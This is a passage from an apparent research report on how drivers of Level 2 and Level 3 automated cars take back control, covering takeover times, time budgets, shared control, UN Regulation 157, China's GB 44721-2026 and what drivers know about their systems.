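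IIHS found little evidence that partial automation as a whole prevents crashes. Nissans that had it crashed less often, but the difference was similar on slower roads, where drivers have little reason to use it, so something else about the cars or their owners may explain the difference. Neither the insurance claims nor the police reports show whether the system was on when the crash happened. Until manufacturers have to record and share this, nobody can calculate how often supervised cars crash per mile compared with the same cars driven by hand. For now, there is much stronger evidence for emergency braking, which acts briefly while a person drives, than for continuous steering, which the driver has to supervise.

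## From takeover request to recovered control

Unlike a supervising driver, a standby driver gets a warning, but she then has only a few seconds to stop what she is doing, understand the traffic and start driving. Most experiments measure how long drivers take to begin taking over. Safety also depends on how long they take to finish, and more on the slowest drivers than on the average driver.

### The steps of a takeover

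Suppose the commuter in the Level 3 car is reading at 100 km/h when crashed vehicles block her lane. The takeover goes roughly like this:

1. The car detects a situation that it cannot handle.
2. It issues a takeover request, usually with a sound and a message.
3. She looks up from her book at the road.
4. She puts the book down and moves her hands to the wheel and her feet to the pedals.
5. She works out what is blocking the lane and whether the next lane is free.
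6. She brakes or steers.
7. She completes the manoeuvre and steadies the car.

The steps in taking back control overlap, and a driver's hands may reach the wheel before she knows what the problem is. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, cites experiments in which the time drivers needed to get physically ready hardly varied between situations. This may be because the movement is largely a reflex.

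According to the review, ISO's *Road vehicles — Human performance and state in the context of automated driving* (2020) defines takeover time as the interval from the takeover request to the start of manual driving. Some researchers consider manual driving to start when the driver is physically ready, for example when she puts her hands back on the wheel. Others, including Liang and colleagues, consider it to start with her first deliberate control input, usually turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%.

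*Takeover time* (2025), an entry in FAME's European vocabulary, adopts the wording of the British standards body BSI (2023), in which takeover time ends with a "significant intentional intervention". This can include pressing the switch that turns the automation off. If a driver presses the switch after 1.5 seconds and first steers after 3 seconds, her takeover time could be 1.5 or 3 seconds, depending on the definition.

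All these definitions of takeover time end before the transition does. ISO models the transition as ending when the vehicle is fully stabilised, which happens after the driver's first input. When a driver has just jerked the wheel by 3 degrees, her takeover time is over, but she has not yet recovered control.

Liang and colleagues describe the driver's first conscious input as the start of meaningful human control. This does not fit the Delft theory well, because the car could already have been under such control while the commuter was reading. Her first input could briefly weaken control if she steers before she has seen the car beside her.

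### Is there enough time?

A takeover is in time only if

takeover time + time to act ≤ time budget

At 100 km/h, a car travels 27.8 metres per second. A time budget of 7 seconds, common in experiments, gives the driver about 194 metres. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. In that time the car covers 76 metres, which leaves 119 metres, or 4.3 seconds at the same speed.

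She might change lanes. In an experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, drivers needed at least 4 seconds after taking over to keep collisions below the rate the researchers had set. If she needs 4 seconds too, the total is 6.72 seconds, and she has about 8 metres to spare. With a takeover time of 3.1 seconds, she would be too late.

If she brakes instead, the car slows down and so takes longer to reach the obstacle. Stopping from speed *v* at a constant deceleration *a* takes *v*²/2*a* metres. At its original speed, the car would cover that distance in *v*/2*a* seconds, so the condition becomes

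takeover time + *v*/2*a* ≤ time budget

Braking at 5 metres per second squared (m/s²) uses 2.8 seconds of the budget, so she must start within 4.2 seconds. Many drivers brake more gently. Wang and Zhou examined real takeovers in which a Level 2 car was closing rapidly on the vehicle ahead. The median peak deceleration was 3.3 m/s², and only 17% of peaks exceeded 5 m/s². Some of those drivers may not have needed to brake harder. But if the commuter brakes at a constant 3.3 m/s², she must start within 2.8 seconds, and the average driver would stop with about 2 metres to spare.

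The table gives the braking needed to stop within the 194 metres, assuming that the car keeps its speed until the driver acts:

| Takeover time | Distance covered before braking | Distance left | Constant deceleration needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 56 m | 139 m | 2.8 m/s² |
| 2.72 s | 76 m | 119 m | 3.2 m/s² |
| 4 s | 111 m | 83 m | 4.6 m/s² |
| 5 s | 139 m | 56 m | 6.9 m/s² |
| 6 s | 167 m | 28 m | 13.9 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can provide |

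Each extra second of delay does much more harm when a driver is already slow to respond. This is one reason a design with a good average response time can still be dangerous. Suppose two car models each have 100 drivers who brake at 5 m/s². In the first, every driver takes 3.5 seconds to respond, and all stop in time. In the second, 95 drivers take 2 seconds and five take 8. The second model has the better average, 2.3 seconds, but its five slow drivers hit the obstacle before touching the controls.

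Some drivers also take much longer than most to take over. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, studied non-emergency handovers, and Wang and Zhou report that their results ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. The slowest drivers may have seen no reason to hurry, so the upper figure does not show how quickly they could respond in an emergency. Stanton argued in The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars* that designers must accommodate the full range of response times, not just the mean or median.

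Drivers who respond quickly can still crash if they have too little time to complete the manoeuvre. Morales-Alvarez and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Driving Systems*, had boxes fall onto a simulated motorway 100 metres ahead of a car travelling at 80 km/h, which gave drivers 4.5 seconds to avoid them. Without assistance, the 23 participants began to steer after an average of 0.9 to 1.4 seconds, depending on what they had been doing, but still hit the boxes in 68 of 92 attempts.

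### What makes drivers slower or faster

The 2019 meta-analysis was the first to combine a large part of this research. Zhang and colleagues collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. To separate the causes, the researchers compared pairs of conditions within the same study:

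| Comparison | Difference in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | 1.35 s longer |
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 s longer |
| Eyes closed instead of alert and without a task* | 1.19 s longer |
| Traffic instead of an empty road* | 0.49 s longer |
| Visual task without a handheld device, instead of no task | 0.29 s longer |
| Request that the driver could anticipate* | 0.54 s shorter |
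| Takeover request instead of none | 0.58 s shorter |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s shorter |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone* | 1.41 s shorter |

\* Based on five or fewer studies.

The effect of the time budget suggests that takeover time depends on motivation as well as ability. Drivers who have more time use it to check their mirrors or adjust their position. Zhang and colleagues therefore doubt that designers should aim for the shortest possible takeover time. They recommend sensors that detect problems earlier and advise against handheld activities where a takeover request could be urgent.

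Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to set a safe time budget. Only five of the studies used real cars, and the averages exclude participants who never responded. They found that conditions with longer average takeover times also had more variation between drivers, but a crash may depend on a very rare event, such as a driver falling asleep.

Liang and colleagues describe the 520 figures as takeover cases. In fact, each is the average or median for a group of drivers, so individual times must have varied even more than the range suggests. Their own review identifies 23 factors that affect takeover time, and the experiments they tabulate show why no single figure works for everyone:

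- Traffic: in a 2016 experiment by Körber and colleagues, young drivers without another task took 2.58 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic.
- Other tasks: a phone conversation added less than 0.4 seconds for the same group. Activities that occupy the hands are probably worse, since the meta-analysis found a much larger delay for handheld devices.
- Warning type: Yoon and colleagues found in 2019 that adding sound and vibration to a visual warning saved between 0.3 and 0.5 seconds.
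- Age: older drivers were about as fast as younger ones in the experiment by Körber and colleagues. In a 2018 experiment by Li and colleagues, drivers had been reading, and the older ones took 4.33 seconds compared with 3.61 for the younger.

The meta-analysis found no consistent effect of age either, and it suggests that older drivers may compensate for slower reactions by being more cautious and taking over as soon as they can.

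Simulators may also give different results from real cars. The review cites 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, which took 1.14 seconds on average, less than half the average in the meta-analysis. The drivers, the situations and the definition of a takeover may all have differed, so this does not show that simulators exaggerate takeover times.

Researchers have recommended time budgets ranging from 5 to 15 seconds. Of the 11 studies that Liang and colleagues list, eight recommended the longest budget they had tested or a longer one, so the recommendations partly reflect which budgets the researchers happened to test. Liang and colleagues use most of these studies to estimate that drivers need another 6 seconds on average after taking over, and this estimate has the same weakness.

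The review also proposes that a time budget can be too long. Results would improve as the budget grew, then slowly get worse, because drivers might treat an early request as a false alarm or find the wait inefficient. The review presents this curve as a starting point for research, without measured values. In one of the experiments it covers, elderly participants preferred 45 seconds to 15, which doesn't fit a short optimum.

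### Nine takeovers in a Delft simulator

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, tested 57 drivers aged 18 to 72 in a simulator at Delft. The car drove itself at 100 km/h on a two-lane motorway and issued a takeover request 7 seconds before it would reach a crash ahead. The driver then had to move into the left lane, pass the crash and return.

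Each driver did this nine times, once for each combination of three traffic densities (0, 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre) and three versions of a memory task. In the harder versions, the driver pressed a button whenever a blue box was in the same position as one or two steps earlier. Nobody crashed. Denser traffic made drivers brake harder, steer more sharply and come closer to a collision, and they also felt less safe and less satisfied. The memory task also brought drivers closer to a collision, but had no clear effect on how hard they braked or how sharply they steered.

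In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) used 466 of the 513 takeovers to study what drivers were thinking and where they looked. Drivers who were more aware of the situation responded faster. The quality of the takeover depended more on spare capacity, the difference between what a driver can do and what the task demands. This supports treating the first response and the recovery of control as separate steps, because different factors help with each.

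The first paper calls the time left after the driver's first input the "takeover buffer". It reports that safety and comfort were best with buffers of 5 to 6 seconds and that longer ones bring little further benefit. However, every request came 7 seconds before the collision, so a driver had a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds only if she responded within 1 to 2 seconds. The result may therefore mean that fast drivers also drove better, or that easy situations allowed both a fast response and a smooth manoeuvre. To find out what extra time does, researchers would have to vary the time between the request and the collision. The experiment also cannot show where the benefit of a longer buffer ends, because nobody had one longer than 7 seconds.

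Another limitation is that the drivers had been busy with a task only briefly. The requests came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started, and the drivers had practised for ten minutes and knew that another request was coming. The experiment does not show how a commuter would respond after 40 minutes of reading or half-sleeping, perhaps months after her last takeover request. If practice and anticipation shorten takeover times, as the meta-analysis found, her response would probably be slower.

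Other research does little to fill this gap. Eriksson and Stanton issued takeover requests at intervals of 30 to 45 seconds, according to The Engineer. Zhang and colleagues wanted to consider how long the car had been driving itself, but too many studies had not reported it.

### Time budgets that adapt to the driver

Most of the Delft drivers would have liked more than 7 seconds, and those who responded slowly wanted the most. Liang and colleagues fitted a line to these preferences:

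preferred time budget = 6.14 + 0.86 × takeover time

A driver who responds in 2 seconds would want 7.9 seconds, and one who responds in 4 would want 9.6. The researchers propose that the car predict each driver's takeover time and add a buffer of 6.35 seconds if the prediction is below 3 seconds, or 5.30 seconds if it is above.

At the boundary, this rule oddly gives a slower driver less time. A driver with a predicted takeover time of 2.9 seconds gets 9.25 seconds, but one with a predicted time of 3.1 seconds gets only 8.4. The researchers' own line would avoid this drop.

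In a preliminary test, the rule matched drivers' preferences with an average error 13% smaller than that of a fixed 7-second budget. The test is weak because the buffers came from the same drivers' preferences, and those drivers had already said that 7 seconds was too short. A fixed budget of 9 seconds might have done just as well, and nobody in the experiment drove a car with adaptive budgets.

Giving more time to drivers who are slow to take over is still sensible, but the car can do this only if it detects the problem sooner. To give 9.25 seconds at 100 km/h, it must recognise the crash from 257 metres away. This is easy for a planned motorway exit but impossible when another vehicle suddenly cuts in. Liang and colleagues accept that their method is not meant for such emergencies. They note that Mercedes-Benz gives drivers a fixed 10 seconds.

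### Takeovers that the driver starts

Everything so far concerns takeovers that the car requests. ISO distinguishes these from two kinds that the driver starts:

- In a mandatory takeover, the driver notices that the system has reached its limits. For example, a Level 2 car follows the wrong lane markings through roadworks, and she takes the wheel.
- In an optional takeover, the system is working properly but she wants to drive, perhaps to leave a congested motorway and find a faster route.

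Without a takeover request, researchers have no obvious moment from which to time the driver's response. They could start when the hazard appears, but a driver may have been watching it for some time before deciding to act. A short interval between her first movement and the system switching off does not mean that she reacted quickly.

Wang and Zhou therefore measured time from when the Level 2 system switched off, typically less than a tenth of a second after the driver began to brake or steer. Their results show that this first input is a poor measure of recovered control. When drivers braked, the average time to collision with the vehicle ahead kept falling for about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off. If the car was still closing in when the system switched off, the danger took a median of 2.1 seconds to resolve, and more than 5 seconds in about a quarter of these cases. Wang and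 Zhou counted the danger as resolved when the car had stopped closing in, or the time to collision had returned to its earlier level, for at least one second.

The time to collision can fall even when a driver is braking hard enough. Suppose her car is 40 metres behind another and approaching it at 10 metres per second, so the time to collision is 4 seconds. If the vehicle ahead keeps a steady speed, braking at a constant 1.25 m/s² is just enough to avoid hitting it, but the time to collision rises immediately only if she brakes harder than 2.5 m/s². If she brakes at a constant rate between these values, she avoids the collision, although the time to collision falls at first.

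The road study only partly complements the Delft experiment. It covers real danger and ordinary journeys, and it follows the driver's response after the first input. But it has no takeover times for standby drivers, because its drivers were supposed to be supervising. Its recordings show the road and the car's signals for 10 seconds before each takeover, but not the driver, so they can't establish whether the driver was inattentive or for how long. Adding the study's 2.1 seconds to a takeover time from a simulator would therefore be a mistake.

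### Sharing control during the handover

In an ordinary takeover, control passes from the car to the driver all at once. Alternatively, the automation can keep helping while the driver gets used to driving again. It can apply forces to the steering wheel, as in the silent-failure experiment in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, or combine the driver's inputs with its own and gradually give the driver's more weight.

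The falling-boxes experiment tested the first method with takeover requests. Collisions fell from 68 to 28 in 92 attempts when the steering wheel guided drivers around the obstacle. Morales-Alvarez and colleagues found the largest improvement after a visual task on a phone, where the number of drivers who crashed fell from 20 to 6 out of 23. The guidance made drivers start steering sooner only after this task, so in the other conditions it must have helped mainly with the manoeuvre itself.

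Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2021), in *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy*, tested combining the driver's and the automation's inputs with 32 drivers. After the request, the driver and the automation each had a fixed half of the control. The vehicle ahead braked violently one second after the request in the ordinary scenario and at the same moment as the request in the urgent one. With shared control, drivers generally kept farther from a collision but tended to brake later, perhaps because they relied on the car's help.

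In the urgent scenario, however, results varied more between drivers, and several crashed with shared control. Only one driver did clearly worse with shared control than without it, so the others who crashed had probably come close to crashing without it too. Zhou and colleagues attribute the worse performance to mental overload and suggest training. Their comparison offers little support for this explanation, because the group that did worse and reported a higher workload consisted of that one driver.

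Neither experiment increased the driver's share step by step. *Human-Machine Shared Control Approach for the Takeover of CACC* (2024) did this for cars that exchange data to follow one another closely. The driver's share of speed control grew as she settled into driving, typically within 10 seconds, and the car's speed fluctuated less than after a direct takeover. However, the driver's share had to stay below 32.7% to keep small changes in speed from growing as they passed back along the line of vehicles. The handover eventually has to exceed that share, so sharing control can only postpone the problem.

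*An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover* (2025) describes a method that adjusts the driver's and the car's shares of control according to how well the driver is doing. This could help drivers who are slow to take over, because the car would support them for longer. The method has worked in computer simulations of a lane change but has not yet been tested with people.

Sharing control makes sense only if the automation can still drive competently after issuing a takeover request. The experiments guaranteed that it could. In the falling-boxes experiment, the guidance steered correctly around the obstacle. Zhou and colleagues presented one takeover request as a sensor failure, yet the automation kept following a recording of an expert driver. A real car with a failed sensor might turn the wheel the wrong way, and the driver would have to steer against it while still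 working out what was happening.

Where the car can still handle the situation, it may not need to share the task with the driver. Morales-Alvarez and colleagues cite an earlier study in which cars avoided a sudden obstacle best when the driver had no control, though drivers found this less comfortable. The commuter's car might not need her help either. If it braked at only 2 m/s² from the moment of the request, it would stop after 193 metres, just short of the crash, even if she kept reading. Stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous too, but the outcome would no longer depend on how quickly she responded.

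## What the car does when the driver does not respond

Average takeover times from experiments leave out people who never responded. On real roads, a standby driver may have fallen asleep, fainted or climbed into the back seat. The car therefore needs to check in advance that the driver is available, strengthen its warnings if the driver ignores them, and perform a minimal risk manoeuvre if there is still no response.

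*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out this sequence in detail for Level 3 lane-keeping systems. The systems work only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The original version, in force since January 2021, limited them to 60 km/h, and amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h from January 2023. Later supplements include one on electromagnetic interference (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2024) and one mainly on lane changes (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2025).

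### Is the driver available?

Under Regulation 157, a Level 3 car must issue a takeover request if its driver leaves her seat for more than a second or unbuckles her belt. It must also look for signs that she could respond, such as blinking, deliberate head or body movements, or use of a control that only the driver operates. If it has not detected at least two kinds of sign in the last 30 seconds, it must warn her at once, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must issue a takeover request.

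Suppose the commuter faints at 100 km/h just after the car has registered both signs. The manufacturer uses all the time allowed for each check and warning, and the car then brakes in its lane as soon as the rules permit:

| Time since the last signs | What happens | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 30 s | The car classifies her as unavailable and warns her | 833 m |
| 45 s | It issues a takeover request | 1,250 m |
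| 49 s | It strengthens the request and adds vibration | 1,361 m |
| 55 s | It begins the minimal risk manoeuvre | 1,528 m |
| 62 s | It stops, after braking at 4 m/s² | 1,624 m |

The car travels 1.6 kilometres with an unconscious driver. This may do no harm for most of that distance, because the car is still driving itself. The delay matters if the car reaches a limit of its automated system in the meantime, or if the driver needs medical help.

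The check is better at detecting an absent or unconscious driver than an unfit one, because drivers who are drunk or absorbed in a film also blink and move their heads.

### From the request to the stop

When the car must issue the request depends on the reason for it:

- Before a planned event, such as a motorway exit, it must leave enough time to stop before the event if she does nothing.
- For an unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings, it must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem.
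- After a failure that prevents the system from meeting the regulation, it must issue the request immediately on detecting the failure.

The request to take over combines a visual signal with sound, vibration or both. The car also shuts off any film or game on its built-in screens, but it cannot stop the driver from doing other things, such as reading a book. Within 4 seconds, the request must become stronger and include vibration.

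The car keeps driving throughout. It may slow down, but normally may not stop yet. The minimal risk manoeuvre can begin no sooner than 10 seconds after the request, except after a severe failure, when it can begin at once. For a planned event, this implies a minimum warning distance. If the car brakes at 4 m/s² from a speed of *v* metres per second, the distance in metres is

10*v* + *v*²/8

This gives 374 metres at 100 km/h and 524 metres at 130 km/h. A car that brakes more gently has to issue the request sooner.

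The car must not drive into an obstacle during the 10 seconds it waits for the driver to respond. Regulation 157 requires the car to be able to stop by itself behind a stationary vehicle or in front of a blocked lane, at any speed at which the system operates. In the earlier example, the car would therefore have to brake for the crashed vehicles 194 metres ahead if the commuter kept reading.

During the minimal risk manoeuvre, the car switches on its hazard lights and aims to slow down at no more than 4 m/s². It may brake harder for a moment to rouse the driver, or after a severe failure. It should stop wherever the risk is lowest, such as on the hard shoulder or in an emergency refuge. If it cannot get there, it stops in its own lane. Only a system that can change lanes during this manoeuvre may operate above 60 km/h. Once the car has stopped, the system switches off and the hazard lights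 stay on. The driver must restart the car before using the system again.

### When there is no time to ask

Some events leave no time for a handover. If braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot prevent a collision, the car must perform an emergency manoeuvre by braking as hard as necessary, swerving, or both. It may swerve across a lane marking only if its sensors cover the front, sides and rear, and if doing so is at least as safe as braking.

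Regulation 157 defines some collisions that the car must avoid without help. One test concerns a slower vehicle that cuts in and keeps its speed. Provided that its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the car must avoid it if

time to collision > *v*/12 + 0.35 seconds

where *v* is the difference in speed in metres per second. The formula corresponds to braking at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.35 seconds. If the car is doing 100 km/h and the other vehicle 60, the threshold is 1.28 seconds, or a gap of about 14 metres. Few standby drivers could even look up in that time.

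The car must continue the emergency manoeuvre until the danger has passed or the driver switches the system off. It is allowed to delay the switch-off while a collision is imminent. These rules are relevant to a concern, reported by the Chinese business outlet Yicai in August 2026, that automated systems might switch themselves off just before a crash.

### The newer UN rules

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving at Level 3 and above, on any kind of road. One is a global technical regulation, a template that countries can choose to put into national law. The EU and 11 countries, including the United States and China, voted for it on 24 June, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The other, Regulation 185, will bind the countries that apply it, but it was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified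 governments of the draft on 30 July and gave them six months to object. It takes effect after that unless more than a fifth of the parties object.

*The UN GTR for ADS*, by the security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that both sets of rules distinguish features that need a "fallback user" from features that do not. A fallback user is roughly what this report calls a standby driver. The car has to verify that she is ready before it transfers control. If she is missing or does not respond, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition".

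Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the method of approval as a "safety case". The manufacturer must argue, with evidence, that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and an authority or assessor reviews the argument. This method suits systems that do more than follow a motorway lane, since no short list of tests could cover every situation they meet. But a safety case is harder to check than a 10-second rule, because the regulator needs expertise and access to the manufacturer's evidence rather than just a stopwatch.

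Regulation 157 will remain for now. A proposed supplement, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), would exempt lane-keeping systems approved under the new regulation.

### China's mandatory standard

China issued GB 44721-2026, a safety standard for autonomous driving systems, on 30 July 2026 and announced it on 4 August. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and replaces a recommended standard from 2024. It applies to passenger and goods vehicles with Level 3 or Level 4 systems but not to automated parking, according to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026).

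The Chinese standard specifies when a car must begin its minimal risk strategy and how it must carry it out. It also requires Level 3 systems to monitor whether the driver is able to take over, 蔺 (2026) reported in the newspaper Beijing Business Today (*L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测*). Regulation 157 already requires such monitoring for motorway lane keeping. The Chinese standard extends the requirement to Level 3 systems on other roads, where a takeover may involve cyclists, pedestrians and junctions. The benefit will depend on what counts as being able to take over, because a test based on blinking would miss many unfit drivers on those roads too.

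Like the new UN rules, the standard uses a careful human driver as its benchmark. The system must be at least as safe as a qualified driver who is concentrating. Inspectors examine the manufacturer's safety organisation and safety file, then an independent laboratory confirms the results on test tracks, on roads and in simulation. Manufacturers must also tell users what the system cannot do and when the user's role changes.

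### Stopping in a live lane

A car that stops in its own lane avoids the hazard ahead but endangers the traffic behind it. The hands-free Fords in San Antonio and Philadelphia both hit stationary cars on motorways. A Level 3 car could comply fully with Regulation 157 and still stop where another vehicle might hit it in the same way.

The ability to change lanes reduces this risk, but the car still needs a gap. Under Regulation 157, a car changing lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre may make an approaching vehicle brake at up to 3.7 m/s², compared with 3 m/s² in an ordinary lane change. Even with this higher limit, the car may not be able to reach a safe place in dense traffic or where the road has no hard shoulder.

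Regulators may also learn little about where cars stop. SAE International pointed out in April 2026, in a proposal listed under GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), that the new UN text did not require manufacturers to report when a car reached its mitigated risk condition in an unsafe place. The text also did not define an unsafe place. Without such reports, a manufacturer could count a stop in the middle lane as a success.

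Somebody also has to reach the car if its driver is unconscious. Shanghai's 2026 rules for test and demonstration vehicles require the operator of an immobilised driverless vehicle to send staff within 15 minutes (*Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, 2026), but a private motorist has no staff to send.

### Limits that the car does not recognise

In an unplanned event, the car asks the driver to take over or performs a minimal risk manoeuvre only if it detects the problem. Regulation 157 requires the system to recognise every situation in which it must hand over control. Manufacturers must declare the types of situation in advance, but the list can include only those that somebody has thought of. The car also checks itself continuously for faults and loss of sensor range. These checks help when a camera is dirty, but not when a working camera misclassifies an object.

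A standby driver offers little protection against these errors, because she may well be looking elsewhere when the car misses something.

Severe failures can damage the equipment that the car needs in order to stop. Regulation 157 gives loss of power, failed brakes and a sudden loss of tyre pressure as examples. The regulation allows for the system no longer meeting its requirements after such a failure, but the system must still aim to transfer control safely to the driver. The car may therefore depend most on the driver in failures that give her very little warning.

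### Drivers who respond badly

Regulation 157 makes it hard to switch the system off by accident. If a driver merely takes hold of the wheel after a request to take over, the car must confirm that she is attentive before it gives up control. It can check that she is looking mainly at the road or a mirror, or that her head is turned towards the driving task. Steering firmly also ends the automation, but the force and time required depend partly on how attentive she is. The car may weaken or suppress an input that would cause an imminent collision.

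None of this tests whether the commuter understands the traffic. A confused response can be more dangerous than no response, because it switches off the system that would have stopped the car. Suppose she wakes 8 seconds after a request, looks up, grabs the wheel and swerves into a car beside her. She passed the check because she was looking at the road. Had she slept for another 2 seconds, the car could have begun its own manoeuvre, and it would have had to assess the neighbouring lane before entering it.

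After the switch-off, emergency braking stays on, and the car may keep correcting the driver's steering while gradually reducing its help. It is not allowed to switch automatically to a Level 2 mode, which prevents her from thinking that she has taken over when the car is still partly driving. The new UN rules may go further, since Inside Global Tech cites disabling the manual controls during automated driving as an example of a safeguard against misuse. This would stop a sudden grab at the wheel from affecting the car, but it would also stop a driver from intervening when she had correctly seen a danger that the car had missed.

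### What a better fallback changes

A simple model shows how the driver's importance depends on the car's own fallback. Let *m* be the share of takeover requests that drivers miss, *f* the chance that the car's fallback then ends in a crash, and *t* the chance of a crash when a driver does take over. The expected number of crashes per request is

*m* × *f* + (1 − *m*) × *t*

Take 10,000 requests, with invented figures. Drivers miss 2% of them, and a takeover goes wrong once in 1,000 times:

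| Chance that the fallback ends in a crash | Crashes after missed requests | Crashes after takeovers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 9.8 | 19.8 |
| 0.5% | 1 | 9.8 | 10.8 |
| 0.05% | 0.1 | 9.8 | 9.9 |

The first improvement nearly halves the number of crashes. The second prevents far fewer, because almost all the remaining crashes follow takeovers. Once *f* is lower than *t*, a driver is safer ignoring the request than obeying it. If the car with the best fallback always used it instead of handing over control while moving, the model would predict 5 crashes instead of 9.9.

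The model leaves out the drawbacks of stopping. A car that stopped at every patch of missing lane markings would block roads, annoy its owner and cause crashes. A driver can keep the journey going by taking over. If the fallback is dependable, she can do this in her own time, perhaps after the car has parked on the hard shoulder, and nobody's safety depends on her waking up. In terms of the Delft theory, the car still tracks everyone's reasons to avoid a crash after she has stopped responding.

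A car that can stop itself safely when the driver does not respond is close to meeting the definition of Level 4. SAE International assigns levels by what designers intend, so a manufacturer could still call such a car Level 3. Who is legally responsible when a driver misses a request to take over is a separate question. The remaining technical differences are where the car can stop and which failures it can survive. SAE International has proposed guidance for the new UN rules under which features with and without a fallback user must both aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). To survive failures, the car needs duplicate equipment, such as a second power supply and a second way to brake and steer. A manufacturer that pays for all this has most of what a Level 4 car needs, and has less reason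 to rely on a driver who may be asleep.

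## What drivers must know, and who teaches and tests them

The tracing condition requires at least one person who understands what the car can do and accepts responsibility for it. The driver is an obvious candidate whenever the car relies on her. Santoni de Sio and colleagues argue that she would need both theoretical knowledge of the system ("know-that") and practical skill in using it ("know-how").

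A driver needs to know the car's limits, which mode it is in, and what she must still do in that mode. She also needs the skill to notice a failure, check the traffic around her and recover control. A driver who has memorised the manual may still brake too late, and a skilled driver may not brake at all because she expects the car to do it.

### What owners know about their cars

Mason, Reyes and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,466 American drivers online for *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*. They asked mainly about adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and following distance, and lane centring, which steers continuously. A car that does both at once is at Level 2. People who had bought a car in the last five years correctly answered about 65% of the true-or-false questions on adaptive cruise control and about 67% of those on lane centring.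 Buyers of new and used cars did equally well.

These scores overstate what drivers knew, because guessing would give 50%. If drivers guessed at random whenever they didn't know an answer, a score of 65% would mean they knew 30% of the answers and guessed half of the rest correctly. Yet about nine in ten owners of cars with adaptive cruise control said they understood it, although 31% were not sure whether they could use it in stop-and-go traffic.

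Few of them had heard about its limits from the seller:

| What buyers remembered the seller telling them about adaptive cruise control | New cars | Used cars |
|---|---|---|
| That the car had it | 67% | 54% |
| How to turn it on and off | 34% | 23% |
| The conditions it needs | 15% | 9% |
| When it may not work as expected | 12% | 6% |

Some buyers had bought their cars up to five years earlier, so they may have forgotten part of what they heard. But 47% of new-car buyers remembered the seller giving a positive opinion of the system, about four times the share who remembered hearing when it might fail.

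Nearly three-quarters of owners had tried to learn about their cruise control, most often by driving with it. Driving teaches them how the car usually behaves, but little about rare failures. Renters have even less information. Among renters who knew that their car had adaptive cruise control, 78% used it, but only 19% said that anyone had mentioned it to them.

European surveys have had similar results. Mason and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of more than 1,300 Dutch drivers, in which between 65% and 83% of those whose cars had assistance systems did not know about them. They also cite *How are car buyers and car sellers currently informed about ADAS?*, in which Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues surveyed more than 700 recent Dutch buyers. More than a third of the used-car buyers had received no information from the seller, compared with 14% of the new-car buyers. *Drivers baffled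 by in-car safety assistance systems*, in Auto Express, reports a 2025 British survey in which 40% of drivers did not get enough information when they bought their cars.

Product names make learning harder. Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting Drivers of Partially Automated Cars through an Adaptive Digital In-Car Tutor*, point out that manufacturers give similar names to systems that do different things, and also that systems with much the same functions are sold under different names. Advertising may also mislead drivers. The Next Web (2020) mentions that Tesla got into trouble in a German court over its marketing of Autopilot, though a court case does not show how many drivers misunderstood the name. In the owner survey that the NTSB cites, owners of some makes were much readier than others to treat a Level 2 car as self-driving. Marketing could explain part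 of this difference, as could differences in the systems or their buyers.

Better-informed drivers are not necessarily more cautious. IIHS's *Information on advanced features is less likely to reach used car buyers* reports that the more buyers knew about their cars' features, the more they trusted them. Knowledge may increase trust, or people who like the technology may learn more about it.

### Which mode is the car in?

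A driver who understands each system in her car can still be wrong about which one is on. *Safe co-drivership with AVs requires advanced Human-Vehicle Interaction and Driver Monitoring Systems* (2024), from the Dutch research institute TNO, warns of this "mode confusion" in cars that combine several levels of automation.

Suppose the commuter's car offers both Level 3 and Level 2. She is reading on the motorway when roadworks end the Level 3 mode, and she takes over. After the roadworks she presses a button, feels the wheel turning by itself again and picks up her book. But she has only switched on Level 2, so nobody is watching the road. Regulation 157 forbids the car to switch itself to Level 2 after a takeover, but it does not stop a driver from switching on Level 2 herself and mistaking it for Level 3.

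In a 2025 road study, Kim and colleagues observed mode confusion after drivers left Level 3 (cited in Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, 2026, *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*). Training can teach a driver to check the mode after every change, but the display has to make the current mode obvious.

### What eleven driving examiners thought

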